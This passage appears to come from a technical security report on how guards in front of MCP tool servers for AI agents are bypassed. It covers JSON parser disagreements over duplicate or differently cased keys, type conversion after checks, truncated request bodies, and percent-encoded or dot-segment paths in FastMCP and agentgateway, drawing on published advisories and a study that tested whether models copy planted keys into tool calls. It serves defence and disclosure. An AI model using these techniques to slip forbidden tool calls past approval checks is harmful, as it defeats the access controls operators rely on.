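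These conversions parse the argument a second time, after the guard has checked it. For example, a `read_report` tool might accept either one path or several, declared as `path: str | list[str]`, behind a gateway guard that refuses any path starting with `private/`. If the argument arrives as the string `["private/salaries.txt"]`, the guard allows it because the string starts with a square bracket. Since the declared type isn't exactly `str`, the SDK then parses the text and gives the function a list containing the forbidden path. This is the reverse of the n8n case, where an array became a string after the check.

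Searching the whole string for "private" is a better rule, but the second parse can defeat that too. The guard's own JSON parser removes only one layer of escapes, so a letter escaped within the inner JSON text stays escaped until the SDK parses that text. A check inside the tool function avoids this problem because it receives the values after conversion.

Some tools deliberately take JSON text as an argument. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found 24 such tools on six of the servers they surveyed. In all 24, only the tool's description mentioned the JSON text, so a guard that relied on the schema would treat the argument as ordinary text. The researchers also asked models to copy a settings object into such an argument. The models copied a quoted 12, a 20-digit integer and `NaN` (a marker for "not a number" that standard JSON doesn't allow) unchanged in 279 of 280 calls. Parsers in Python,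 Go and JavaScript handled these values differently.

### How two official SDKs treat the same values

The MCP project publishes official SDKs in several languages, and they do not always accept the same arguments. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested two of them with 24 inputs designed to expose differences in type handling. They call the SDKs X and R, and are withholding the names while their reports to the maintainers are open. For 21 of the inputs, one SDK accepted the input and the other rejected it. Both SDKs accepted one of the remaining inputs and rejected the other two.

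| Input | SDK X | SDK R |
|---|---|---|
| 20 integers too large for 64 bits | Accepts | Rejects |
| The string "12" for an integer field | Converts to 12 | Rejects |
| `NaN` | Rejects | Rejects |
| A number too large to represent, `1e999` | Rejects | Rejects |
| A string containing a null character | Accepts | Accepts |

The headline figure overstates the problem, because 20 of the 21 disagreements concern very large integers and the SDKs therefore differ in only two respects. In each case one SDK refused the call, which does no harm beyond the failed call. The researchers did not build an attack from type conversion, and they say it would allow one only where a guard bases its decision on a value that a later component converts.

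Suppose that a tool has an argument `count`, and that its schema sets a `maximum` of 10 but no `type`. Like `maxLength`, `maximum` applies to only one type, and that type is numbers. The string "12" therefore passes, and an executor that uses SDK X receives the number 12. Adding `"type": "integer"` makes the validator reject the string.

Large integers can cause errors even when they are not converted from text. Stack Y, another component in the study, reads them as floating-point numbers and loses the last digits. If the integer is an account number, the guard may check one account while the executor acts on another.

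### Whether to convert at all

The argument for lenient conversion is that it makes more calls succeed. If a client always sends lists as strings, an error message doesn't help, because the next attempt will contain the same mistake. A strict server couldn't offer that client any tool that takes a list. The Python SDK is also fairly selective about what it converts, since it leaves a parameter alone if its declared type is plain `str`. If a parameter accepts only lists, the call would fail without conversion, and the string can't reasonably have been meant as anything else. The ambiguity arises mainly with parameters such as `str | list[str]`, where both readings are valid.

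However, when an argument is converted after the check, the tool runs on a value that no guard or user approved. SDKs X and R also convert values differently, so a guard can't reproduce the conversion without knowing which software runs behind it, and that software may change when someone updates the server.

Converting string arguments can also hide a fault in the schema that is simpler to fix. Aident's *MCP Tool Arguments Arrive as Strings*, a troubleshooting guide on a company blog, discusses a report from 30 July 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sent numbers, arrays and objects as quoted text when the tool's schema gave no type for the parameter. The guide recommends correcting the schema and warns against parsing every incoming string as JSON. If the report is right, a missing `type` lets the validator accept any value and also prompts the client to send the wrong type.

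The Python SDK's comment gives no failure rate, so it is hard to estimate how much reliability a strict server would lose. Most of the security risk comes from the order of the steps. A system can safely convert "12" to 12 if it does so before the guard runs and then passes the converted value to the executor. A guard in front of someone else's server can't ensure this, so the cautious choice is to refuse a string wherever the schema declares another type, even though some legitimate calls will fail.

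## Two programs that read one JSON message differently

The Python SDK for MCP deliberately converts some arguments after a guard has checked them. A guard and an executor can also end up with different arguments when neither converts anything, because they parse the same characters by different rules. This parser disagreement doesn't require a bug in either program, because the JSON standard leaves several decisions to whoever writes a parser.

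### What the JSON standard leaves open

Here is a set of arguments for `read_report` that gives the path twice:

```json
{"path": "sales/spring.txt", "path": "sales/summer.txt"}
```

A JSON object that repeats a name is still valid JSON. The current internet standard, RFC 8259, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), only recommends that the names in an object "SHOULD be unique". If they aren't, the behaviour of the receiving software is unpredictable. Many parsers return only the last of the duplicate pairs, others report an error, and some return all the pairs. There are also parsers that keep only the first.

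The people responsible for JSON have known about this gap since at least 2013. Bray wrote in *JSON Lesson* (2013) that he had only just learned that repeated keys were legal, and he asked readers not to use them. JavaScript's specification already said that a later value overwrites an earlier one. That June, Crockford proposed a similar rule for every language in *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013). Under his rule, a parser should reject repeated keys, and if it doesn't, it must take the last value. He would have liked to forbid repeated keys but thought it was too late. RFC 8259 adopted neither part of his rule. In October 2025, a reader reported its "SHOULD" sentence as an error because a parallel JSON standard has no such recommendation, but a reviewer rejected the report the next day, according to RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025).

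Two programs can also read the same number differently. RFC 8259 lets a parser limit the range and precision of the numbers it accepts. Many programs store numbers in double-precision floating point, which represents every integer exactly up to 9,007,199,254,740,991 (2<sup>53</sup> − 1) but not every integer above that. JavaScript therefore reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, while Python keeps all the digits. A parser may also accept text that isn't JSON. Python's standard parser accepts `NaN`, and Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that the parser turns the number `1e999` into infinity.

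The third gap is in how parsers match keys to fields, which the JSON standard doesn't cover. Some parsers return a general object containing whatever keys the text had. Others, called typed decoders, fill a data structure that the programmer declared in advance, so they have to match each key to a field. Go's standard decoder, `encoding/json`, ignores letter case when matching, so a Go program that declares a field `path` will also fill it from `Path` or `PATH`.

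| Arguments | Python's `json`, default settings | Go's `encoding/json`, filling a field `path` |
|---|---|---|
| `path` is spring, then `path` is summer | summer | summer |
| `path` is spring, then `Path` is summer | spring, plus a separate key `Path` | summer |
| Only `Path` is present, and is summer | No `path` | summer |

The second row is the most troublesome, because both programs accept the message and read a plausible path from it. When two keys match one field, Go's decoder processes them in order, and the later one replaces the earlier one or merges with it. Go's documentation used to say that the decoder preferred an exact match, which could easily suggest that it would use `path`. The documentation now explains that this preference applies when two declared fields could match one key.

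### Escapes, which parsers read alike

Every JSON parser decodes escapes, so they don't add a fourth gap. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave twelve parsers three documents with escapes in a value, a key and a path, and all twelve agreed on all three. The standard's one exception is an escape for half of a surrogate pair, the two-part code that JSON uses for less common characters. Half a pair stands for no character, and programs may do anything with it, including crash.

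The trouble starts when one of the two programs isn't a JSON parser. A filter that looks for confidential data often searches the raw text of a call:

```python
def allow(arguments_text):
    return "private" not in arguments_text
```

If one letter of the word is written as an escape, this search misses the word, but the executor's parser converts the escape back to the letter. Bray warns of the same mistake when software compares names without converting escapes first. It may treat `"a\\b"` and `"a\u005Cb"` as different, although both stand for an a, a backslash and a b.

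Searching the parsed values instead of the raw text prevents escapes from hiding a match. However, the raw text contains both copies of a repeated key, while the parsed object usually contains only one, so the guard now depends on which copy its parser keeps.

### The Go SDK and letter case

In a March 2016 Go issue thread about the letter-case rule, a maintainer writing as rsc conceded that the behaviour had security implications and had surprised him a little. But the documentation described it clearly, and he doubted that security concerns should dictate how a general-purpose package behaves. His position has some merit, since changing the rule would have broken programs that relied on it. Still, go-jose, a library that handles signed and encrypted JSON messages, uses a modified copy of Go's package that matches names exactly and rejects repeated keys, as go-jose's *Safe JSON* explains.

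In *encoding/json*, Shoemaker (2025) eventually clarified the sentence about exact matches and added a section on security. Go's *package json* now warns that systems with several independent parsers may read one object in different ways. Eight months after that change, the warning turned out to apply to MCP's official SDK for Go.

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for calling functions through JSON messages. It requires field names to match exactly, including letter case. The Go SDK decoded these messages with `encoding/json`, so it accepted `Method` in place of `method`. GitHub's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-27896, adds that Go's decoder also treats the old long s (ſ) as s and the kelvin sign as k. A guard that lower-cased every name would therefore still miss names spelled with ſ, which is already lower case.

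A malicious client or server could use this to get a message past a proxy. If the proxy identifies tool calls by the `method` field and a message names that field `Method`, the proxy may forward the message without identifying it as a tool call, but the Go SDK will process it as one.

GitHub notes that the TypeScript and Python SDKs match case exactly and would reject such messages. They should do so when the odd spelling replaces the correct one. But when a message contains both spellings, a program that matches case exactly can ignore the extra field, and then no program in the chain raises an error.

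The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.1 by replacing Go's decoder with another library, `segmentio/encoding`. Francesco Lacerenza of the security firm Doyensec had reported it, and the advisory rates it 7.0 out of 10.

### A gateway that rewrote the call

Envoy AI Gateway, which routes traffic between AI clients and the services behind them, had the same fault until version 0.6.0. It used the Go SDK's decoding function along with a second JSON library, Sonic, which also ignores letter case by default. The consequences were worse than in the SDK, because the gateway wrote the message out again before forwarding it.

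GitHub's *GHSA-4GPH-2HHR-5MWG* (2026) sets out the sequence. With harmless tool names, the important part of the message would be:

```json
{"name": "read_report", "Name": "list_reports"}
```

1. A proxy in front of the gateway matches names exactly. It reads `read_report`, finds that the policy permits this tool, and forwards the message.
2. The gateway decodes the message into a structure with one field for the tool's name. Both keys match the field, and the later one wins, so the field now contains `list_reports`.
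3. The gateway serialises the structure. Go writes each field under its declared spelling, so the output contains a single key, `name`, with the value `list_reports`.
4. The tool server receives an ordinary, well-formed call to a tool that the proxy never approved.

A strict parser in the tool server doesn't help here, because the message no longer contains anything irregular when it arrives. The gateway treated requests for prompts and resources, which an MCP server can also offer, in the same way.

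Doyensec demonstrated the flaw by running a proxy, the gateway and a tool server together. The proxy logged that the harmless tool had passed its policy check, while the server logged a call to the restricted one. The proxy had also logged the full incoming message, including the second name, but someone reading only the policy decisions would have seen nothing wrong.

Despite this, GitHub rates the flaw's severity as moderate, and GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) gives it 3.7 out of 10. The scores for the gateway and the SDK come from different versions of the rating system, so they can't be compared directly. A low score for the gateway is defensible, though, because the flaw matters only where a separate component upstream of the gateway decides which calls may run. A check inside the gateway would presumably have used the same decoded name that the gateway sent on.

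The advisory recommends that the gateway match case exactly, refuse unknown fields in the parts of a message that the protocol defines, and avoid rewriting messages without a good reason. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz want gateways to forward a freshly written version of each call they approve. Which advice applies depends on whether the gateway is the component that approves calls. A gateway that only routes should leave the message alone, because rewriting can undo an earlier approval. If the gateway does the approving, it should forward its own version, because the executor could read the original bytes differently.

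Exact matching in the guard alone doesn't solve the problem either, since the executor may still ignore case. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz say they have reported three deployed products in which the check and the action treat letter case differently.

### How the replacement parser brought a new disagreement

The library that the Go SDK adopted in version 1.3.1 ignored a null character (the character with code zero, normally invisible) at the end of a key. If a message contained both `path` and `path` followed by a null, a guard would read them as two different keys and would probably ignore the longer one as unknown. The SDK would treat them as a repeated `path` and keep the last copy.

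GitHub's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026) appeared on 19 March, three weeks after the database entry for the letter-case flaw, and credits the same researcher. It rates the new flaw 8.2, higher than the letter-case flaw that the change of library had fixed. The library's developers removed the behaviour in version 0.5.4, which the Go SDK adopted in 1.4.1. The advisory lists every earlier SDK release as affected. Releases before 1.3.1 used Go's own decoder, so they had the letter-case flaw instead, but upgrading to 1.4.1 fixes either flaw.

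Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested the library before and after the repair and found that the two versions differed only on inputs with a null character. The library ignored letter case in their tests, as Go's decoder does, so the SDK presumably turns on a stricter setting. They conclude that each fix removed one mismatch between parsers and left the others in place. A new parser has its own rules for repeated keys, odd characters and large numbers, and a regression test for the reported bug checks only one of them. Running the old and new parsers on the same set of awkward inputs and comparing the results would be a better test.

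Go contributor dsnet writes that the proposed second version of Go's JSON package rejects repeated names by default because they are a security risk. Another participant in the same discussion cites the CouchDB database, whose JavaScript parser once read a user record as having no special roles while its Erlang parser read the same record as an administrator's.

### A policy that saw only the start of the message

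Two programs can also read a message differently because one of them didn't receive all of it. agentgateway, an open-source gateway for agent traffic, lets administrators write policies as short expressions that can refer to the body of a request. Reading a body of unlimited size could exhaust the gateway's memory, so it stores at most `maxBufferSize` bytes.

Before version 1.4.0, the gateway gave a policy inspecting an oversized body only the first part, without indicating that it was cut off, and forwarded the complete body to the tool server. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, tested a rule that refused any request containing a certain word. The rule blocked a short request containing the word. When filler pushed the word past the size limit, the policy received only the harmless beginning, and the tool server received the whole request.

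Version 1.4.0 has two variables for the body. According to agentgateway's *CEL reference*, `request.body` is available only if the whole body fits within the limit. If the body is longer, an expression that uses `request.body` fails to evaluate. `request.bodyPrefix` contains as much of the body as fits. The prefix suits rules that check the beginning of a file, such as the bytes that identify its format, but not rules that search for something that could be anywhere in the body.

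A failed expression doesn't necessarily stop the request. These two rules look equivalent:

```yaml
- deny: 'string(request.body).contains("private")'
- require: '!string(request.body).contains("private")'
```

With only one of them in place and no other rules, version 1.4.0 behaves as follows:

| Request | With the `deny` rule | With the `require` rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short, without the word | Forwarded | Forwarded |
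| Short, with the word | Refused | Refused |
| Over the limit | Forwarded | Refused |

This happens because agentgateway treats an expression it can't evaluate as false, according to its *HTTP authorization* documentation. A `deny` rule refuses a request when its expression is true, so a false result doesn't block the request. A `require` rule refuses a request unless its expression is true, so the documentation recommends it for mandatory conditions. An `allow` rule also fails safely on its own, but another `allow` rule may still match and let the request through.

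This makes the upgrade slightly risky for anyone with an old `deny` rule. Earlier versions caught a forbidden word near the start of a long request. Version 1.4.0 can't evaluate the rule for any long request, so according to the documented logic, the rule catches nothing in them. The fix lets administrators write a sound policy, but they have to rewrite the rule themselves, and the `require` version refuses every oversized request, including harmless ones. Both rules also search the raw text, so a forbidden word with an escaped letter still gets past them.

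Other products handle the limit differently. Envoy Gateway's *Request Buffering*, the documentation for an older release of a related but separate product, describes a buffer that rejects an oversized request with an error, so the policy's author doesn't decide how to handle it. Cloudflare's documentation of its request body fields describes a firewall that gives rules the truncated text and sets a field called `truncated` to true. A rule can then refuse the incomplete request, but only if its author remembers to check the field.

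Truncation can also happen before the call leaves the agent framework, since arguments often arrive as a stream. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut argument documents off at ten points and gave the fragments to six parsers. When the cut fell in the middle of 12, the partial parser in LangChain, a popular agent framework, closed the object and returned 1. Python's strict parser and two Go decoders rejected the fragment. LangChain's behaviour is useful for showing progress, but a guard that used the result would check 1 instead of 12.

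### How often parsers disagree

The cases so far were found one at a time, and each advisory describes its case as a bug in one component. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz instead tested many components on the same inputs. Their harness has a generator that writes the test documents, a thin wrapper around each parser, and a comparator. Each wrapper passes the identical bytes to the parser's real code and returns either the parsed call or a rejection. The comparator counts a disagreement only if both parsers accept the document and give different values for the key under test. It separately records cases where one parser accepts the document and the other rejects it.

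For keys, the generator wrote 22 inputs for a small tool with three arguments: an action, a path and a count.

| What is odd about the key | Inputs | Where parsers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It appears twice, spelled identically | 7 | Python set to keep the first copy, against the other parsers that return a general object |
| A second copy ends in a null character | 4 | The unrepaired `segmentio` library, against every other deployed parser |
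| It has different letter case, and the normal spelling is absent | 11 | Between three groups: parsers that return a general object, Go's decoders, and two official MCP SDKs |

Eleven of the parsers were deployed software. Of the 55 possible pairs among them, 43 disagreed on at least one input. No pair disagreed on ordinary documents.

The figure of 43 depends a good deal on how the parsers are counted. Three of the eleven are Python's standard module with different settings, and keeping the first copy isn't its default. Two more are the versions of `segmentio` before and after its repair. In 30 of the 43 disagreeing pairs, one parser returns a general object and the other fills declared fields. Some of these disagreements are less alarming than they sound. On the letter-case inputs, for example, the general parser finds no action, so a guard that requires one would refuse the call. The two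 official SDKs agreed on all 22 inputs, although they convert types differently.

So the count doesn't show how many real systems are vulnerable. Two Go decoders read the same message differently, so a parser's language is a poor guide to its behavior. Whether the parser returns a general object or fills declared fields matters more. A difference in parsing is dangerous only if the guard's decision depends on the key in question. The researchers met that condition in several complete attacks on test systems, in which the guard approved and logged one call while the executor ran another.

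### What models will and won't write

To exploit a repeated or disguised key, an attacker who can only plant text in a document needs the model to copy that key into its tool call. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz asked ten models to copy values from a document that also contained repeated keys, keys with a null character and keys in unusual letter case. In 25 trials with each model, none wrote any of these keys into the call itself.

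A parsed object can't show whether a key was repeated, so only 75 of the 250 trials, those with the three raw-text models, count as evidence about repeated keys. The researchers ran 120 more trials with four different ways of asking for both copies, and again found no repeated keys. All 250 trials count for keys with a null character or odd capitals, because those would have been visible in a parsed object too.

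Escapes didn't survive in a harmful form either. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 copied an escaped word in all 25 of its trials, but in 15 it wrote the plain word, which a filter can detect. In the other 10 it also escaped the backslash, so the executor received a literal backslash followed by a code, which it did not decode into a letter.

The attacks on keys therefore mostly need a different attacker, one who controls a program on the route, such as a gateway or a router between the provider and the agent, or who can send messages directly to an MCP server. A framework that parses a call and writes it out again removes repeated keys and unnecessary escapes, so an attacker has to insert those after the framework has rewritten the call. But keys with odd capitals or a null character can pass through the framework unchanged.

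The protection doesn't cover JSON text inside a string. When models copied a settings object into an argument that holds JSON text, they usually kept its odd keys as well as its odd values: a repeated key in 81 of 86 calls, a key with a null character in 65 of 78, and a key in unusual letter case in 82 of 84. A guard that doesn't parse the string checks none of those keys. The tool server then parses the string, making its own choices where the JSON standard leaves them open, and this time the text comes from a document that an attacker may have written.

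## Tool arguments placed in URLs and file paths

The string `sales%2Fspring.txt` would pass a type check or a stricter parser, because it is an ordinary string until a later program puts it into a URL. Many tools do this because they are thin wrappers around an existing web service. They write the arguments into a URL, send a request and return the reply. The service may then use part of that URL as a file name, and file names follow different rules from URLs.

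### Reserved characters and percent-encoding

RFC 3986 (Berners-Lee et al., 2005), the internet standard for URLs, sorts characters by whether they can act as punctuation.

| Characters | Role in a URL | Does percent-encoding change the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| `: / ? # [ ] @` | Reserved: separate the main parts | Yes |
| `! $ & ' ( ) * + , ; =` | Reserved: can separate smaller parts | Yes |
| Letters, digits and `- . _ ~` | Unreserved: ordinary text | No |

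To use a reserved character as ordinary data, a program replaces it with a percent sign and the two hexadecimal digits of its code. A slash becomes `%2F` and an ampersand becomes `%26`. Because the percent sign starts each of these sequences, a literal percent sign must become `%25`.

The last column of the table matters most to a guard. `reports/sales/spring.txt` has three segments, while `reports/sales%2Fspring.txt` has two, the second of which contains a slash, so the two addresses are not equivalent. `%73ales` and `sales` are equivalent because `%73` is the letter s, and any program that handles the URL along the way may replace one with the other. A program that receives a URL should split it at the punctuation before decoding the pieces, because if it decodes first, it can mistake a slash in the data for a separator.

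A guard could reduce URLs to a standard form before comparing them with a denylist. Berners-Lee's URI standard describes how, with steps such as putting the host name in lower case and decoding unreserved characters. However, its methods suit a cache better than a guard. They strictly avoid false matches, which would make a cache serve the wrong page, but they miss some equivalent URLs, which only makes a cache fetch a page twice. With a denylist, each missed match lets a forbidden call through. No amount of processing can catch every match, because the owner of two domain names can serve the same resource from both.

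### Decoding the same string twice

RFC 3986 says that programs "must not percent-encode or decode the same string more than once". Suppose a file is named `growth%20chart.txt`, with a literal percent sign. In a URL this becomes `growth%2520chart.txt`. Decoding it once restores the name, but decoding it again turns `%20` into a space and produces `growth chart.txt`, which is a different file.

Decoding twice is an ordinary bug that opens the wrong file, but it becomes a security problem when a check runs between the two decodings. Microsoft disclosed and fixed this fault in its web server, IIS, in security bulletin MS01-026 in May 2001. The server decoded the path in a request, ran its security checks on the result, and then decoded the path again before acting on it. If an attacker encoded a reference to a parent folder twice, it still looked like ordinary text during the check and took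 effect only after the second decoding. Attackers could run programs outside the web folders, and the Nimda worm used the fault in September 2001.

### One path through a gateway, a web framework and a file system

Suppose a gateway forwards `read_report` calls to a web service at `/reports/{path}`, and the reports folder contains a file called `private.txt`. A call arrives with the path `%70rivate.txt`, where `%70` is the code for the letter p. The toy guard allows the call because the argument doesn't contain the word "private".

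The table shows how three versions of the system handle the value. In the last one, the web framework decodes the path, and then the service's own code decodes it again.

| Stage | Gateway copies the value as it is | Gateway encodes, service decodes once | Gateway encodes, service decodes twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument in the tool call | `%70rivate.txt` | `%70rivate.txt` | `%70rivate.txt` |
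| Path in the URL | `/reports/%70rivate.txt` | `/reports/%2570rivate.txt` | `/reports/%2570rivate.txt` |
| After the web framework | `private.txt` | `%70rivate.txt` | `%70rivate.txt` |
| Name given to the file system | `private.txt` | `%70rivate.txt` | `private.txt` |

The toy guard would refuse only the cells that contain `private.txt`. It would have to run after the web framework in the first system and just before the file opens in the third. The second system follows the standard. It looks for a file whose name literally begins with a percent sign, finds none, and returns an error.

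The outcome depends on the number of decodings minus the number of encodings, which is one in the first and third systems and zero in the second. A guard that inspects the argument would have to decode it that many times before looking for the word. The number isn't in the tool's schema, and it changes if someone repairs the gateway. The guard lets forbidden names through if it decodes too few times and refuses harmless ones if it decodes too many.

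For a tool like this one, the guard can avoid the problem by rejecting percent signs. The anchored pattern in the repaired schema shown earlier, which permits only lower-case letters before `.txt`, rejects every encoded spelling without decoding anything. This approach doesn't work for a tool that must accept arbitrary file names or search terms.

### Dot segments

A path segment that consists of a single dot means "here", and one that consists of two dots means "one level up". These dot segments let one page link to another nearby without giving the full address. Before sending a request, a program removes them, and Berners-Lee gives the procedure. It moves the path from an input to an output one segment at a time, discards single dots, and deletes the last segment of the output whenever it meets a double dot. For `/reports/sales/./../spring.txt` it goes like this:

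| Output so far | Still to process |
|---|---|
| (empty) | `/reports/sales/./../spring.txt` |
| `/reports` | `/sales/./../spring.txt` |
| `/reports/sales` | `/./../spring.txt` |
| `/reports/sales` | `/../spring.txt` |
| `/reports` | `/spring.txt` |
| `/reports/spring.txt` | (empty) |

Double dots count only when they fill a whole segment, so `..spring` is an ordinary name. If a path contains more double dots than there are levels to climb, the procedure drops the extra ones without raising an error. Double dots can't change the host, so a request that climbs too far still goes to the same server.

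File systems also treat two dots as the parent folder, but they sometimes reach a different location than the URL procedure does. On a Unix-like system, `sales` might be a symbolic link, an entry that points to a folder elsewhere. The file system then takes `sales/..` to mean the parent of that other folder, while the URL procedure removes `sales` from the path. A guard that simplifies a path as text can therefore approve one location while the executor opens another.

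### How a FastMCP request left its prefix

FastMCP is a Python framework for building MCP servers and clients. Its `OpenAPIProvider` component reads an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of a web service, and turns the listed operations into MCP tools. The operator chooses which operations to describe, and agents should be able to reach only those.

An operation's address often contains a placeholder, as in `/api/v1/reports/{name}`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026), versions before 3.2.0 filled the placeholder with the argument's text and did not encode it. With the harmless value `../help`, the request took shape as follows:

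1. The function `_build_url` replaced `{name}` with the value, which gave `/api/v1/reports/../help`.
2. It passed the result to `urljoin`, a function in Python's standard library that combines a base address with a path. `urljoin` removed the dot segments, which left `/api/v1/help`.
3. FastMCP sent the request to that address, with the authorization headers that the operator had configured for the service.

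With more `..` segments, the request could leave `/api/v1/` and reach an administrative address that was not in the specification. `urljoin` resolved the path correctly. The mistake was passing it a path in which the caller's data could no longer be distinguished from the template's own punctuation.

This was serious because FastMCP attached the operator's key to whatever request it built, while a caller who contacted the administrative address directly would have needed a key. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request its operator didn't intend. A guard that approved calls by tool name would have logged a report lookup, and a schema that required `name` to be a string would have accepted the value.

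MITRE's *FastMCP OpenAPI Provider has an SSRF & Path Traversal Vulnerability* (2026), the catalogue record of 2 April, contains two severity scores. GitHub gives the maximum of 10.0 and assumes an attacker with no account. Red Hat, which ships FastMCP in its Satellite product, gives 8.5 and describes an attacker who has already logged in. Red Hat's assumption fits a server that authenticates its clients, but an attacker who steers the model through planted text doesn't need to log in. The path traversal in the advisory leads to other addresses on the same service, because double dots can't change the host. Red Hat's explanation of SSRF as a way to send requests to any domain is true of SSRF in general, but not of this path traversal.

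OSV's *PYSEC-2026-338* (2026) lists every release from 0.1.0 to 3.1.1 as affected. The entry doesn't identify the version that introduced the fault, so the list may include early releases that never had it. Upgrading to 3.2.0 fixes the fault.

### What the encoding fix does

GitLab recommends fixing this by passing the value through Python's `quote` function with `safe=""` before substitution. By default, `quote` leaves slashes unencoded because programmers often use it on whole paths. Setting `safe` to an empty string makes it encode them too. `../help` then becomes `..%2Fhelp`, which is a single path segment, so `urljoin` has no `..` segment to resolve.

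Encoding also handles the other reserved characters. An unencoded question mark in a value starts the query, the part of a URL that carries extra parameters, so any template text after the placeholder is no longer part of the path. A number sign similarly cuts the address short. A fix that only searched for `../` would have missed both characters.

The vulnerable function also converted every argument to text with `str`, so it accepted an array. But in Python, `str(["spring"])` produces `['spring']`, including the brackets and quotation marks, so a one-element array isn't reduced to its element as it was in n8n.

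### Dots need a check of their own

The dot is an unreserved character, although GitLab includes it with the slash, the question mark and the number sign in its examples of reserved characters that encoding turns into plain data. `quote` leaves the dot unchanged whatever the setting. Writing it as `%2E` wouldn't help, because the two forms are equivalent and a program that normalises URLs should turn `%2E` back into a dot.

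As a general rule, then, percent-encoding stops a value from adding new segments, but it doesn't stop the value from being a dot segment. In a template such as `/reports/{name}/summary`, the value `..` passes through encoding untouched, and the path becomes `/summary` once a program resolves it. The value can climb only one level for each placeholder it fills, so this is a much smaller opening than unencoded substitution. (FastMCP 3.2.0 may well reject such values by other means. The point applies to any program that fills in URL templates.)

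A program that fills one segment of a URL or file path should refuse a value that is exactly `.` or `..` and encode any other value. If an argument may contain several segments, the program should split it at the slashes, test and encode each piece, and join them again. Searching for two dots anywhere in the text would wrongly refuse a file called `spring..final.txt`.

Encoding protects the URL only until the receiving service decodes it. The service correctly turns `..%2Fhelp` back into `../help`, but if it then appends that text to a folder path and opens the result, the `..` refers to the parent folder. The code that opens the file therefore needs its own check that resolves the full path, including symbolic links, and confirms that the result is inside the permitted folder. Checking only that the resolved path starts with the permitted folder's path as text isn't enough, because `/srv/reports-old`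 also starts with `/srv/reports`.

### The same gap in other gateways

Like FastMCP, agentgateway can translate MCP calls into ordinary web requests, and it had a similar fault until version 0.12.0. It didn't sanitise the values it put into paths, queries and headers, according to GitLab's advisory of 5 March, *CVE-2026-29791* (2026). A caller could add path or query parameters and extra headers, according to GCVE's *GHSA-v2x6-wwfw-r2rq*, but only where an operator used the feature that converts MCP calls to OpenAPI requests.

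An ampersand separates parameters in a URL query, much as a slash separates segments in a path. If a gateway copies the value `spring&format=full` into `/search?q=` without encoding it, the service receives two parameters, even if the tool declared only one. Writing the ampersand as `%26` keeps the whole value in `q`.

Headers are harder to repair by encoding, because the danger can lie in which headers a call sets and not only in what they contain. Guan describes how version 0.12.0 handles each part of the request:

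| Part of the request | Treatment from version 0.12.0 |
|---|---|
| Path | Percent-encodes each substituted value |
| Query | Percent-encodes both names and values |
| Headers | Accepts only those that the OpenAPI schema declares, and doesn't let arguments replace existing or protected ones |

The header rule is an allowlist, and it would hold even against a header that the developers hadn't thought of.

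The advisory scores this agentgateway fault at 4.9 out of 10, while the FastMCP fault scored 10 under the same version of the scoring system. The mechanisms are similar, so the difference must come largely from the assumptions. The agentgateway score is based on an attacker who has an account and faces a difficult attack with limited effects. The FastMCP score is based on an attacker without an account, an easy attack and complete loss. Whether either score is right for a given installation depends on who can send tool calls and what the service behind the gateway would do with a stray request, so those two questions are a better guide for users than the score.

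The person who reported the agentgateway fault, writing as spacewander, had also tested Higress, LiteLLM and Unla. According to Guan's summary, the four projects used different languages and HTTP libraries, but in each of them a tool argument could alter parts of the outgoing request beyond the value it was supposed to supply. The affected parts included paths, queries and headers, though Guan doesn't specify in the summary which project had which problem. Four projects are too few to estimate how common the fault is, but they make it unlikely that a defect in one language or library caused it, and filling a template by replacing text is the obvious way to write this code in any of these languages.

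Guan adds that the HTTP library can't fix the URL afterwards, because nothing in the finished URL marks which slashes came from the template and which from the argument. Only the program that fills the template has both pieces separately, so that program has to do the encoding.

### How ToFu tests paths and URLs

The advisories don't show how common such faults are in the tools themselves. The best evidence so far is the October 2026 study of ToFu by Ananto and colleagues, which found verified bugs in 343 tools. ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that runs other software on large numbers of unusual inputs. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool that reads a file outside its folder usually finishes normally and returns the contents, so ToFu needs another way to detect violations.

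ToFu takes the rule from the tool's description, which is the only place where `read_report` limits the path to the reports folder. It gives a language model the tool's name, description and schema and a list of prewritten checks, and the model selects the checks that apply. Most of the 74 checks in the full collection are tied to an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and the rest are more general. The model also decides what the tool should do with a hostile value: return an error, return something harmless such as an empty list, or accept it because the tool exists to process such text. ToFu then runs each tool for 60 seconds on changing inputs that fit the schema, and fixed code judges the results without the language model.

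File paths have two such checks. The first counts a normal reply as a violation if the argument contains parent-folder references or an absolute path and the tool was supposed to refuse it. The second works only for tools written in Python. It records every file the tool opens, resolves the double dots and symbolic links in the path, and tests whether the file lies within the permitted folder. Someone has to specify that folder in ToFu's configuration, because descriptions seldom name it.

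The researchers tested how much the results depend on reading the descriptions. When the model chose the checks, three full runs each produced between 100 and 102 unverified path traversal reports. Without the model, ToFu ran only its 11 permanent checks and those triggered by events in the tool. It reported no path traversal, and SSRF reports fell from around 40 to 4. Evidently, neither a testing program nor a guard can tell from the type "string" alone that an argument is a path.

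ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. The researchers reproduced the bugs by hand and read the source code to check what each server was meant to do, so that they wouldn't count a tool designed to run scripts as faulty for running one. "Verified" means that a bug passed this review. They rejected 103 candidates as not vulnerable and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs on 118 servers. There are more affected tools than bugs because several tools can share the same faulty code.

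| Kind of bug | Verified bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text repeated unescaped in the output | 115 | 45% |
| Path traversal | 64 | 25% |
| Forged lines in log files | 58 | 23% |
| SSRF | 7 | 3% |
| Other | 9 | 4% |

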